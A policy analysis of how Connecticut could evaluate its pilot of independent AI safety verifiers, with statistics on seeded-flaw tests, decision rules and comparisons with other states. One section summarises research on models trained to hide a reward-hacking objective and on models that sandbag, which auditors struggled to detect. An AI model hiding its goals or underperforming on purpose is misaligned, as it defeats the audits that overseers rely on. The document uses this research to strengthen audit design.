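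New York City's experience shows that a legal duty doesn't guarantee audits either. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. These employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city can fine employers that don't comply.

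The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller made 13 recommendations.

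DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Enforcement also suffered because the department had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, or it may not use such a tool at all. Job applicants often can't tell which, so they don't know whether they have grounds to complain.

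Illinois should find it easier to spot a missing audit, because only a few developers earn more than $500 million a year and build the most advanced models. Officials can check each one's website for its audit summary. If Connecticut made verification compulsory for everyone who sells a chatbot, its position would be closer to New York's, and it would first need a way to identify the companies covered.

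## How to tell whether a pilot worked

Connecticut's pilot is meant to evaluate independent verification, so it can succeed even if verification proves useless. That evidence would keep the state from making a bad programme permanent. The pilot would fail if legislators still could not tell whether the verifiers' findings were right, even if dozens of companies had taken part.

The evaluators need to answer four questions:

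1. Did the department run the programme as designed?
2. Did companies take part?
3. Were the verifiers' findings accurate?
4. Did harm fall?

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. The department might approve five verifiers on time and 40 companies might join, yet the verifiers might miss half of the dangerous faults. Accurate findings may also change little. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly under the new audit rules, but the factories that cut their pollution were mostly the dirtiest ones. An audit can also examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* notes that New York City's law on hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

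### What the law asks the evaluators to consider

In section 47, the Connecticut General Assembly requires an evaluation of the pilot's "performance and impact", including how far it advanced its purposes. It lists six matters that the evaluation criteria "may take into account", four of which correspond roughly to the four questions.

| Question | Matter listed in section 47 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
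| Did the department run it as designed? | Structure, requirements and implementation | Deadlines for approving verifiers |
| Did companies take part? | Extent of industry participation | A target, and any distinction between careful and careless companies |
| Were the findings accurate? | Effectiveness of the verification standards | Any check on the findings themselves |
| Did harm fall? | Whether the pilot met its goals, including its target levels of harm prevention | A baseline, a comparison group and the target levels |

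The verifier's accuracy gets the least attention. A verifier can apply an excellent standard carelessly, so someone has to test whether it notices faults, as well as evaluating the standard.

The criterion on harm is weaker than it looks because it refers to the pilot's metrics and target levels, and section 47 doesn't set any for the pilot as a whole. It only requires each verifier to propose its own in its application. If the evaluators simply used these, a verifier with a lax target would succeed more easily than one with a strict target.

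The other two matters are the pilot's effect on innovation and economic growth, and whether the state should continue, expand or change the pilot. Twenty verified chatbots won't have a visible effect on Connecticut's economy, so the evaluators could instead ask each company how many weeks verification delayed its product, how much staff time it took, and whether it helped win customers.

The list is optional, so the evaluators could also leave out harm or participation. They should use this freedom to add a direct measure of accuracy.

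### Who evaluates the pilot

The Department of Consumer Protection evaluates its own pilot, in consultation with the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy. The institute develops the criteria and methods, and submits the report to the legislative committee responsible for consumer protection. In its analysis of the earlier version of the bill, the Office of Legislative Research named the institute as the evaluator in a one-line summary but the department in the detailed explanation.

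The department therefore judges its own decisions. If a verifier turns out to be careless, the officials who approved it must report that they chose badly. The institute decides what to measure, but the department holds the verifiers' data and draws the conclusions.

The institute seems a reasonable choice for its part of the work. UConn's *DPP Welcomes the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy* (2021) describes it as nonpartisan and says its work includes designing and overseeing pilot programmes. Its mission statement also includes independent research and evaluation. But it specialises in public policy, so it will probably need a technical laboratory to help test the verifiers, and the state's cost estimates include no money for one.

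The institute has some protection against a department that wants good news. Its report must include the evaluation's results but "need not be limited to" them, so the institute can publish its own analysis and say where it disagrees. It may have only the month between the two deadlines to do this. The department could help by giving the institute the raw data throughout the pilot and letting it choose which verifications to re-check.

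Section 47 also sets no deadline for the criteria. The institute could legally write them in December 2028, when everyone already knows the results and which measures would make the pilot look good. By contrast, the same act gives the working group for the fire inspection pilot until 1 December 2026, a month before that pilot must start, to specify the baseline data, plan the data collection and develop a method for scoring violations. The institute could follow this example by publishing its criteria before the department approves the first verifier.

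### Why counting incidents won't settle the matter

Counting injuries is a poor way to judge a pilot this small and short, because the count will mostly reflect luck.

Imagine 20 verified models, each with a 5% yearly chance of a serious incident if verification has no effect. The law takes effect 15 months before the evaluation is due. Even if all 20 models were verified on the first day, the expected number of incidents would be

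20 × 0.05 × 1.25 = 1.25.

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−1.25), or about 29%. If verification halves the risk, the expected number of incidents falls from 1.25 to 0.625 and the chance of seeing none rises to 54%.

| Serious incidents in 15 months | Chance if verification has no effect | Chance if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 54% |
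| One | 36% | 33% |
| Two or more | 36% | 13% |

If an evaluator starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, 15 months without an incident would raise their estimate of the chance that verification halves the risk only from 50% to 65%. A single incident would be almost no evidence either way, though newspapers would probably treat it as proof that verification had failed.

The real pilot will provide even less evidence, because verifiers may have only nine months to work. If they verify the 20 models at an even pace, the average model will have been verified for four and a half months by the deadline. The chance of no incidents is then 69% if verification does nothing and 83% if it halves the risk. If no incidents occur, the evaluator's confidence that verification halves the risk would rise only from 50% to about 55%.

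To reliably detect a halving of the risk in 15 months, the state would need roughly 750 verified models and as many comparable unverified ones. Connecticut's five verifiers could verify far fewer than 750 models in that time.

A larger pilot would still need a fair comparison, because the companies that volunteer may be safer than the rest to begin with. Counting recorded incidents could also make a successful programme look harmful, because verifiers look for problems that unverified companies never notice. For example, if verification cut the true number of incidents from ten to five but raised the share recorded from 30% to 90%, the recorded number would rise from 3 to 4.5.

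#### A comparison by lottery

If more companies apply than the verifiers can handle at once, the state could create a fair comparison by drawing lots to decide who goes first. For example, 20 of 40 applicants would start immediately and the other 20 would wait six months. Because all 40 volunteered and were assigned by lot, the careful companies should be spread fairly evenly between the two groups.

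The evaluators would compare test scores instead of injuries. A laboratory could run the same secret set of 1,000 crisis conversations on every chatbot at the start and again after six months. Suppose the first group's average failure rate fell from 4% to 1%, and the waiting group's fell from 4% to 3%. Chatbots would evidently have been improving anyway, and verification would account for about two percentage points of the first group's three-point drop.

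Companies in the queue may fix their products early to prepare for verification, which would make its effect look smaller. The results also wouldn't show how verification affects companies that refuse to volunteer. The main obstacle to this design is that there may be no queue, since few manufacturers paid for the FDA's outside inspections. Without a queue, the evaluators could compare each company's scores before and after verification, but they would have trouble separating the effect of verification from the general improvement in AI.

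### Planting flaws

A verifier's accuracy is much easier to measure than harm, because an evaluator doesn't have to wait for anything to go wrong. In a seeded-flaw test, the evaluator gives the verifier a system with known defects and counts how many the verifier finds.

To test the verifiers, a university laboratory could make several faulty versions of an ordinary medical chatbot. One might approve ibuprofen for people on warfarin, but only late in a long conversation. Another might stop referring users to a helpline when they switch to Spanish, and a third might reveal details from a previous user's conversation. A cooperating company would then submit the chatbots as its own products, because verifiers who knew they were being tested would probably search harder than usual.

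Suppose the laboratory plants 20 flaws, and one verifier finds 16 while another finds 10. Their detection rates are 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points. If both really had the same ability, their best estimated rate would be 65%, and the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it varies by chance, would be

√(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 0.15.

The gap is therefore about two standard errors. Two equally good verifiers would differ by six or more flaws about 7% of the time, so the result is a good reason to investigate the lower-scoring verifier but not to remove it. Among five equally good verifiers, the highest and lowest scores would differ by at least six flaws more than a third of the time, so a league table based on 20 flaws would be misleading. With 80 flaws and the same detection rates, the gap would be four standard errors.

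It also matters which flaws each verifier found. If the second verifier's 10 are all among the first one's 16, the first is probably better, and neither found the other four. If the second found all four that the first missed, they have different strengths, and a company that hired both would have learned of all 20.

A verifier could get a perfect score by declaring every chatbot dangerous, so the laboratory should include some without planted flaws. A verifier that finds 16 of 20 planted flaws may find fewer than 80% of real faults, because real faults may be subtler than the ones the laboratory thought of. The planted flaws should cover different languages, lengths of conversation and levels of difficulty. The evaluators should report the results for each kind separately, since a verifier could find 80% of the flaws overall and still miss every one in Spanish.

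#### How AI auditors have done in such tests

Researchers have tried similar tests on advanced models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers, and to hide that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden aim. The fourth did not find it, and that team could only send prompts to the model, with no access to its internal workings or training data.

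Four teams are too few to prove that access explains the result, but it is still a concern for Connecticut, where a verifier may get little more access than an ordinary user. In the seeded-flaw test, the evaluators should give verifiers the same access as their real clients do, because extra access would make them look better than they are.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them. Verifiers may do better at finding ordinary chatbot faults, which nobody has tried to hide. But the study is a reason to test verifiers on the most difficult risks they claim to cover, since good results on medical advice may not carry over to deception.

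Better evidence on accuracy would also help outside Connecticut. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the audits' pitfalls.

### Second opinions and random re-checks

Planted flaws test verifiers on artificial problems. To test verifiers on real products, evaluators can ask two or more to check the same model separately.

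Two verifiers can agree often just by chance. If each independently passes a random 90% of models, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If these verifiers actually agreed 90% of the time, their kappa would be only 0.44. The evaluators would learn more from models close to the target level, where a careless verifier is most likely to reach the wrong verdict.

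Two independent checks can also help estimate how many faults both verifiers missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Say the first verifier finds 12 faults in a chatbot and the second finds 9, including 6 that the first also found. The first verifier found 6 of the second's 9, so it seems to find about two-thirds of all faults. If its 12 faults are about two-thirds of the total, that suggests there are about 18. Together the verifiers found 15 different faults, so about three remain.

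If the verifiers tend to miss the same flaws, they will agree more often and this estimate will be too low. The evaluators therefore need to plant flaws as well as get second opinions.

If the department in Connecticut does not have two verifiers that cover the same risk, it could ask a laboratory outside the programme for a second opinion, as Gujarat's reformers did.

The laboratory could also re-check a random sample of finished verifications. If 8 of 40 verifications are unsound, re-checking 10 gives a 92% chance of catching at least one. If only 2 are unsound, the chance is 44%, so a sample of 10 can expose a widespread problem but may miss a rare one. The institute should draw the sample, because a verifier would choose its best work.

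### Time, cost and corrections

Evaluators need little more than good records to track the days from a company's application to the verifier's finding, the hours of work, and the fee. They should separate first checks from reassessments, since paying $50,000 once is very different from paying it after every major update. Averages can also mislead, since one investigation as expensive as METR's into the Hugging Face incident would make a dozen simple checks look far more expensive than they were.

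Corrections matter more than the number of certificates. For each fault a verifier found, the department could record how serious it was, whether the company fixed it, and whether the fault was gone when the verifier tested again. A raw count of corrections would be easy to inflate, because a verifier could demand 50 trivial changes and miss one answer that could get someone killed. AI evaluators could copy the fire inspection pilot, in which the state fire marshal must specify a standard method for scoring each violation by how severely it endangers life.

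Corrections are also the best available evidence that accurate verification reduces harm. If verifiers found 30 serious faults and companies fixed 25, those products are probably safer, even if nobody can say how many injuries the fixes prevented. But some companies would have found the faults anyway, so evaluators should ask whether the company already knew about each one.

All this would cost money that the pilot doesn't yet have. If a seeded-flaw test cost as much as a $50,000 verification, testing five verifiers once would cost $250,000, plus the laboratory's time. That is within the range analysts expected the institute to spend on a consultant for its workforce study. If the state can afford only one extra measure, it should choose the seeded-flaw test, because section 47 already lets the commissioner collect the verifiers' data on time, cost and corrections.

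### A pilot with targets: the single audit for medical devices

The pilot for the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) shows how written targets can work. Under the program, one outside audit can satisfy regulators in several countries. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada and the United States launched the pilot in January 2014, and it ran until the end of 2016. Japan joined in June 2015, according to a timeline from AFDO (2016), an association of food and drug officials.

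According to the version history in FDA's *Proof of Concept for Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Pilot* (2016), the regulators first issued their measures in August 2014. This was seven months after the pilot began but a month before the first audit, so they set the targets before they had any audit results. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) gives the outcomes.

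| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports that followed the rules on format and content | Over 70% | 88% of 108 sampled reports |
| Regulators' agreement about the same reports | Over 80% | Measure dropped |
| Reports that all participating regulators could use for decisions | Over 80% | 59% of 61 sampled reports |
| Steps in the audit method that needed correcting | Under 5% | No formal requests for changes |
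| Steps in the method for assessing auditors that needed correcting | Under 25% | No formal requests for changes |
| Length of audits compared with the planned time | 100% to 120% | Met in 16 observed audits, one of which the manufacturer ended early |
| Canadian device licences that the candidate auditors could cover | Over 75% | About 95% of licensed manufacturers |
| Manufacturers taking part | Over 10%, or about 330 sites | 161 sites, under 5% |

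The regulators met five of the eight targets, missed two and dropped one. The 59% result was the most useful because it showed that many reports weren't good enough for the pilot's central purpose. The shortfall was too large to blame on sampling. However, the reports met the target for three of the four regulators when counted separately, and many of the inadequate reports became usable after the auditors supplied more information. In response, the regulators added two annexes to the audit method and made the report template more specific. Without a numerical target, they could easily have described the same reports as broadly satisfactory.

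Some of the successes are less convincing. The regulators counted the two methods as sound because nobody had formally asked for changes, although they had heard informal reports of problems with the method for assessing auditors. Auditors may not complain because they are busy or don't want to annoy a regulator. A Connecticut evaluator who counted complaints about verifiers could miss problems for similar reasons. Planting flaws and checking whether verifiers find them would be a better test.

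The regulators also lowered the passing score for audit reports from 90 points to 80, in a revision dated February 2017, two months after the pilot ended. They may have had a good reason, since the revision lists its implementation date as November 2016 and FDA simplified the scoring tool at the same time. But the final report doesn't show how many reports would have reached 90, so readers can't tell whether the pilot would have met its original standard.

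They dropped the agreement measure because the regulators judged the reports against different requirements and so couldn't be expected to reach the same conclusion. Connecticut would have the same problem if it compared the verdicts of verifiers with different targets, so the evaluators should instead compare the faults and failure rates that the verifiers report.

Recruitment was the pilot's biggest weakness. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in *Medical Device Audit Program Needs More Industry* that auditors had completed only about ten audits by July 2015. The pilot had recruited 45 manufacturers by its halfway point, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. Connecticut's evaluation is due after less time than that, so the institute should expect small samples and plan to check every verification if there are only a few.

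Most of the eight targets measured whether the regulators ran the programme as designed and whether manufacturers took part. None measured whether auditors found the real faults in a factory or whether devices became safer. The targets were enough to show that one audit could often replace several, but Connecticut has to find out whether the checks themselves work.

The regulators nevertheless concluded that the pilot had "satisfactorily demonstrated the viability" of the programme, in a statement quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute. By then they had made the main decisions. In December 2015, with a year of the pilot left, Canada announced that the single audit would replace its own scheme. The full programme opened in January 2017, nearly six months before the final report came out, and participation doubled in that time. *Value and Compliance Medical Device Single Audit Program*,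 in Today's Medical Developments, explains that Canada was the only one of the five countries to make the audit mandatory, from January 2019. Manufacturers that sold there therefore had a reason to join early, whatever they thought of the pilot's results.

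## From evaluation to recommendation

Connecticut's evaluation can lead to a permanent verification scheme only if legislators pass a new law. The Department of Consumer Protection must recommend legislation by the end of 2028. The university institute then has a month to report the results to the legislature's consumer protection committee, which has no duty to hold a hearing or a vote. Section 47 doesn't specify who should receive the department's recommendation, so the institute should include it in its report.

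Connecticut elects its whole legislature every two years, so the legislators who receive the report will have been elected in November 2028. Some may never have heard of the pilot.

The pilot runs for 26 months after the report, and the evidence should improve a lot in that time. By the end of 2029, it could cover 21 months of verification instead of nine. Legislators could ask for a supplement in 2029 and decide in 2030, but they would have to request it because section 47 requires only one report. Waiting for the 2031 session would be risky, since it opens less than three months before the pilot ends.

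### The choices in the law

The Connecticut General Assembly lets the institute consider whether the state should continue, expand or modify the pilot, or make it permanent. Continuing it means keeping the same rules with a later end date, which makes sense if too few companies have taken part to judge the pilot. Expanding it, for instance by approving more than five verifiers, makes sense only if the existing ones are accurate. Modifying it could fix a known gap, such as the lack of a procedure for amending an approved application. Making it permanent removes the end date, so abolishing it later would require a law.

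The list leaves out letting the pilot lapse, although that is what will happen if legislators do nothing.

If the programme is to continue, the institute may also consider which agency should run it and what information that agency needs. The attorney general's office knows the state's AI laws, but companies would be sending their test results to an office that might sue them. Companies might feel safer with the economic development department, which is already planning the AI sandbox, but a department that tries to attract businesses may not welcome a strict verifier. Whichever agency runs the programme will need to know about every refusal and serious fault, and whether the company fixed each fault.

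The institute must also evaluate the pilot against its actual purpose. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) describes the pilot as a way to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, but section 47 sets up a check against safety standards. An evaluation of legal compliance would help legislators decide whether to hire auditors, but it would give them very little evidence of whether verifiers can spot a dangerous chatbot.

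### A decision rule written in advance

A decision rule specifies which results will lead to which choice. Section 47 doesn't contain one, but the institute could publish one with its evaluation criteria before the department approves the first verifier.

The rule needs a threshold for accuracy. Legislators could set it by asking how many dangerous products they would tolerate among the verified ones. Suppose that 20% of the chatbots that companies submit are dangerous, and that verifiers wrongly refuse 10% of the safe ones. If verifiers catch a share *d* of the dangerous chatbots, the share of dangerous ones among those that pass is

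0.2 × (1 − *d*) / (0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8 × 0.9).

To keep this to about 5%, verifiers must catch about 80% of the dangerous chatbots. If planted flaws are a fair substitute for real ones, the rule might be:

1. If verifiers find fewer than 50% of the planted flaws, the pilot lapses.
2. If they find at least 80% and at least 20 companies took part, the programme becomes permanent.
3. In all other cases, the state modifies the programme, extends it once for two years and tests the verifiers again.

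The table applies this rule to three invented results, with 20 planted flaws for each of five verifiers.

| Companies taking part | Planted flaws found | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 of 100 | Make it permanent |
| 6 | 88 of 100 | Modify and extend |
| 40 | 35 of 100 | Let it lapse |

The pilot with 40 companies shows why the rule should come first. If verifiers caught only 35% of dangerous chatbots, 15% of the chatbots they verified would be dangerous, compared with 20% of those submitted. The certificates would be worth very little, yet the department could truthfully announce that 40 companies had joined within months.

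The 88 flaws found show that the tests work, but demand is low, with only six companies taking part. Another two years under the same rules would probably attract only a few more, so the state should change the incentive for companies, for example by favouring verified products in public purchasing.

When a result is near a threshold, a second test would be fairer than either approval or rejection. If verifiers found 78 of the 100 flaws, for example, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 70% to 86%, so they might well be good enough.

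Legislators should approve the thresholds, because deciding how many dangerous chatbots to tolerate is a value judgement. The department should be able to depart from the rule if it publishes its reasons. For example, if one careless verifier missed most of the flaws, removing it would be better than ending the whole pilot.

### Why the pilot may be renewed by default

Without a rule for turning results into a recommendation, evaluators can use nearly any result to argue for renewal. They can take high participation by companies as evidence of demand, low participation as evidence that the programme needs more time or better incentives, and missed flaws as evidence that the verifiers need more practice.

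The wording of section 47 also favours renewal. The department must "recommend legislation", but the pilot can end on schedule without any. An official who thought it should lapse could still recommend a short law on what happens to existing verifications, though an extension is the more obvious proposal. If the department favoured a lapse, it would also be recommending the end of its own programme. By then up to five verifiers and their clients will have invested in the pilot, while the people a bad verification might injure won't know that it could affect them.

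The end date offers some protection, because supporters have to get an extension through both chambers. But they could add the extension to a long bill about something else, which is how the pilot became law.

### Virginia's study

Virginia's legislators began with a licensing bill and ended up with a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have required the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) to license verifiers for named risks, on nearly the same terms as Ohio's bill. VITA would have published the verifiers' annual reports, with sensitive details removed. Verifiers would have had to report significant risks they noticed outside the scope of their licences. The bill offered verified companies no protection in court.

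On 28 January, a committee of the Virginia General Assembly was still working on a version of the bill that dealt with verifiers under VITA. By 24 February, the bill required a study instead. It passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), and Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed it by mid-April.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) assign the study to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The commission must consider:

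- the risks of AI used in the state
- whether measurable metrics for those risks exist
- existing standards for developers and deployers
- how anyone evaluates whether safeguards work
- what other states do
- what a verification framework would cost.

The study must consider licensing, and whether VITA or another agency could run it, only if it recommends a framework. This order is sensible. Connecticut requires applicants to supply metrics, while Virginia first asks whether usable ones exist. The study still can't show whether companies would volunteer or how accurate verifiers would be.

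The commission's deadline was 1 November 2026. It is unclear whether the commission met it and what it recommended. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *JCOTS Full Commission Meeting* (2026), an agenda for 5 August, includes companion chatbots, app stores and AI in clinics, but not verifiers. The schedule of the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (2026) listed only two more meetings that year, on 8 October and 4 November, the second three days after the deadline.

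Recommendations in Virginia can quickly become bills. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (2025) voted on 18 policy recommendations in 2025, endorsing ten as bills and one as a budget amendment for the next session. Its chair, Delegate Cliff Hayes, introduced the House version of the verifier bill, so he leads the body that is judging an idea he sponsored. In October 2026, Hayes said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner, 2026, in *Delegate*).

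The legislature's watchdog, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, also made recommendations on AI regulation that month. Dickens (2026), in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*, reported a call for more expertise in overseeing the state's own use of AI and in drafting AI laws. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22 (2026)* also directs the creation of a rapid-response AI task force.

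Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, reported the watchdog's findings that the state had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks. If VITA became the licensing agency, these problems would make it struggle to judge a verifier's proposed level of acceptable risk. Connecticut's evaluators should ask whether the Department of Consumer Protection has the necessary expertise, although the department would be assessing itself.

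### California's reports

California's law, as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires two kinds of report. The Government Operations Agency must report its working groups' findings to the legislature, but the law sets no deadline. That report can improve the rules without showing how well anyone follows them. Verifiers must report every year to both the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation.

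The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them where appropriate. It can therefore correct a bad rule without waiting for legislators, whereas the Connecticut department would need a new law to change section 47. But California's legislators never have to decide whether the scheme should continue.

| State | Who advises legislators | Main evidence | Deadline | If legislators do nothing |
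|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Department and university institute | A pilot | 31 January 2029 for the institute's report | The pilot ends in March 2031 |
| Virginia | A legislative commission | A study | 1 November 2026 | The state has no verifier scheme |
| California | State agency and verifiers | Working groups and annual reports | None for the working groups' report | The scheme continues |

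### When one state accepts another's verifiers

Connecticut's evaluation must include a survey of other states' bills, laws and executive actions that recognise independent bodies to verify AI safety. The survey doesn't have to cover federal or foreign schemes, though the department may add them.

The department may have few results to survey and may end up comparing the wording of untested laws instead. Unless California designates a verifier before the end of 2027, its first annual report will come too late for Connecticut's evaluation.

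The evaluation must also recommend legislation on reciprocity "where appropriate and advantageous". Under reciprocity, Connecticut could let verifiers approved by another state work within its borders, accept verifications they issued elsewhere, or do both. The main argument for reciprocity is cost. A company that needed a separate $50,000 verification in each of ten states would pay $500,000, even though much of the testing would be the same.

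Reciprocity is difficult when states accept different levels of risk. Suppose Connecticut's verifier lets a chatbot miss at most 1% of users in crisis, and a verifier in another state allows 2%. A chatbot that misses 1.5% should fail in Connecticut. But if Connecticut accepted the other state's verifications, the company could get the chatbot verified there instead, and the 2% limit would in effect apply in both states. Connecticut's cap of five wouldn't prevent this kind of verifier shopping across state lines.

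Public Act 26-100 contains two models for dealing with such differences. Connecticut's engineering board may license an engineer from another state if that state's standards are no lower than its own. The state may also excuse an estate agent from the uniform part of its examination if the agent scored well enough on the national test in another state within the past two years.

The rule for engineers would be hard to apply to AI, because Connecticut's verifiers may not agree with one another on targets. The rule for estate agents is more promising, since Connecticut could accept another verifier's test results without accepting its verdict. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot's failure rate is at most 2%, a verifier needs 149 conversations without a failure, and a 1% target needs 299. A chatbot that had passed the first 149 would therefore need only 150 more to meet the 1% target.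 This works only if the two verifiers define a failure in the same way and use similar kinds of conversation.

Agreements will probably have to cover one risk at a time. CDT find that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse AI in different settings, so two states with the same target may still need different test conversations.

Connecticut would also have to amend its rule on evidence. A verification counts in court only within its "state-approved scope", and another state's approval might not qualify. The new law should require the other state to notify Connecticut when it suspends a verifier, because otherwise a worthless verification could remain valid in Connecticut for months.

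### If Congress acts first

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause could therefore end or shrink Connecticut's pilot before the institute reports on it.

The effect of a federal preemption clause on Connecticut's pilot would depend on how broadly Congress and the courts defined its scope. The U.S. House of Representatives bill is about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. A clause limited to those risks would probably leave Connecticut free to approve verifiers for medical advice or crisis referrals, but one covering all state AI model safety rules could displace the whole pilot. A clause between these extremes could lead to lawsuits over whether it covers an ordinary medical chatbot built on one of the advanced models.

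Connecticut could argue that its pilot imposes no requirements on AI companies, so a federal law that displaced only state requirements wouldn't affect it. That argument would help less if the law also reserved the approval of verifiers to the federal government.

The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, but members can reintroduce it in the next Congress, which sits from January 2027 to January 2029. The institute's report is due a few weeks after that Congress ends. If a broad federal law displaced the pilot in July 2028, verifiers that had started in April would have had three months to work, and Connecticut might never get its evaluation. Even a bill that never passed could discourage companies from paying for a state verification that might soon be worthless.

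Supporters of preemption can reasonably argue that a model capable of helping someone build a weapon is dangerous in every state, and that fifty sets of rules would waste testers' time. But without state pilots, Congress would have less evidence about how good verifiers are. Congress could avoid this by exempting temporary, voluntary state pilots from preemption. The bill would at least let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals, so Connecticut could still get some information about the largest developers.

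The department can reduce the damage by collecting evidence early. If it planted flaws in the verifiers' first tests and published what it found within weeks, a federal office could use the results even if the pilot ended.

### Should a public body do the testing?

The department could instead recommend a system in which a public laboratory tests AI products and private verifiers aren't needed. New York announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University in November 2025, and a state university centre like this could do the testing. The federal government already evaluates models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

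The best argument for a public laboratory is that it doesn't need to please clients. It could fail a large developer's chatbot without losing two-thirds of its income. It could also run the same tests on every product and publish comparable scores. Elected officials could answer for the level of risk it accepted. It could test chatbots already on sale without anyone's permission by buying a subscription.

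CAISI was able to test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 because anyone can download them. It needs companies' cooperation to examine unreleased models. A state laboratory would need the same cooperation unless legislators gave it a legal right of access, and they could give private verifiers that right too.

Public testers can also come under pressure. The Secretary of Commerce presented the DeepSeek results as a sign of American dominance in AI, which shows that a government may have its own interest in the outcome, though it doesn't make the tests wrong. A governor who wanted an AI company to build offices in the state might not welcome a report that the company's chatbot was dangerous. A university laboratory would be more independent of the governor, but its researchers might hope for grants from the same company.

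A single laboratory would also have no rival to catch its oversights, such as forgetting to test in Spanish. Some problems are hard for everyone, as Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, found with models that deliberately underperformed.

The cost depends mostly on pay. At the $141,820 a year that Connecticut's analysts allowed for a project manager, five testers would cost about $709,000. If each check took one tester ten weeks, they could complete about 23 a year, at roughly $31,000 each before computing costs. If the laboratory had to spend $400,000 a year on each tester to compete with AI companies, a check would cost about $87,000. Taxpayers would pay for the checks unless the state charged the companies a compulsory fee.

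Connecticut could compare public and private testing during the pilot. A university laboratory could check ten of the verified chatbots from scratch, without seeing the verifiers' findings, and record its hours and the faults it found. If it found more serious faults than the verifiers did, for less money, legislators would have a good reason to prefer public testing. A different laboratory should plant the flaws used to test the verifiers, because the first would be evaluating its own competitors.
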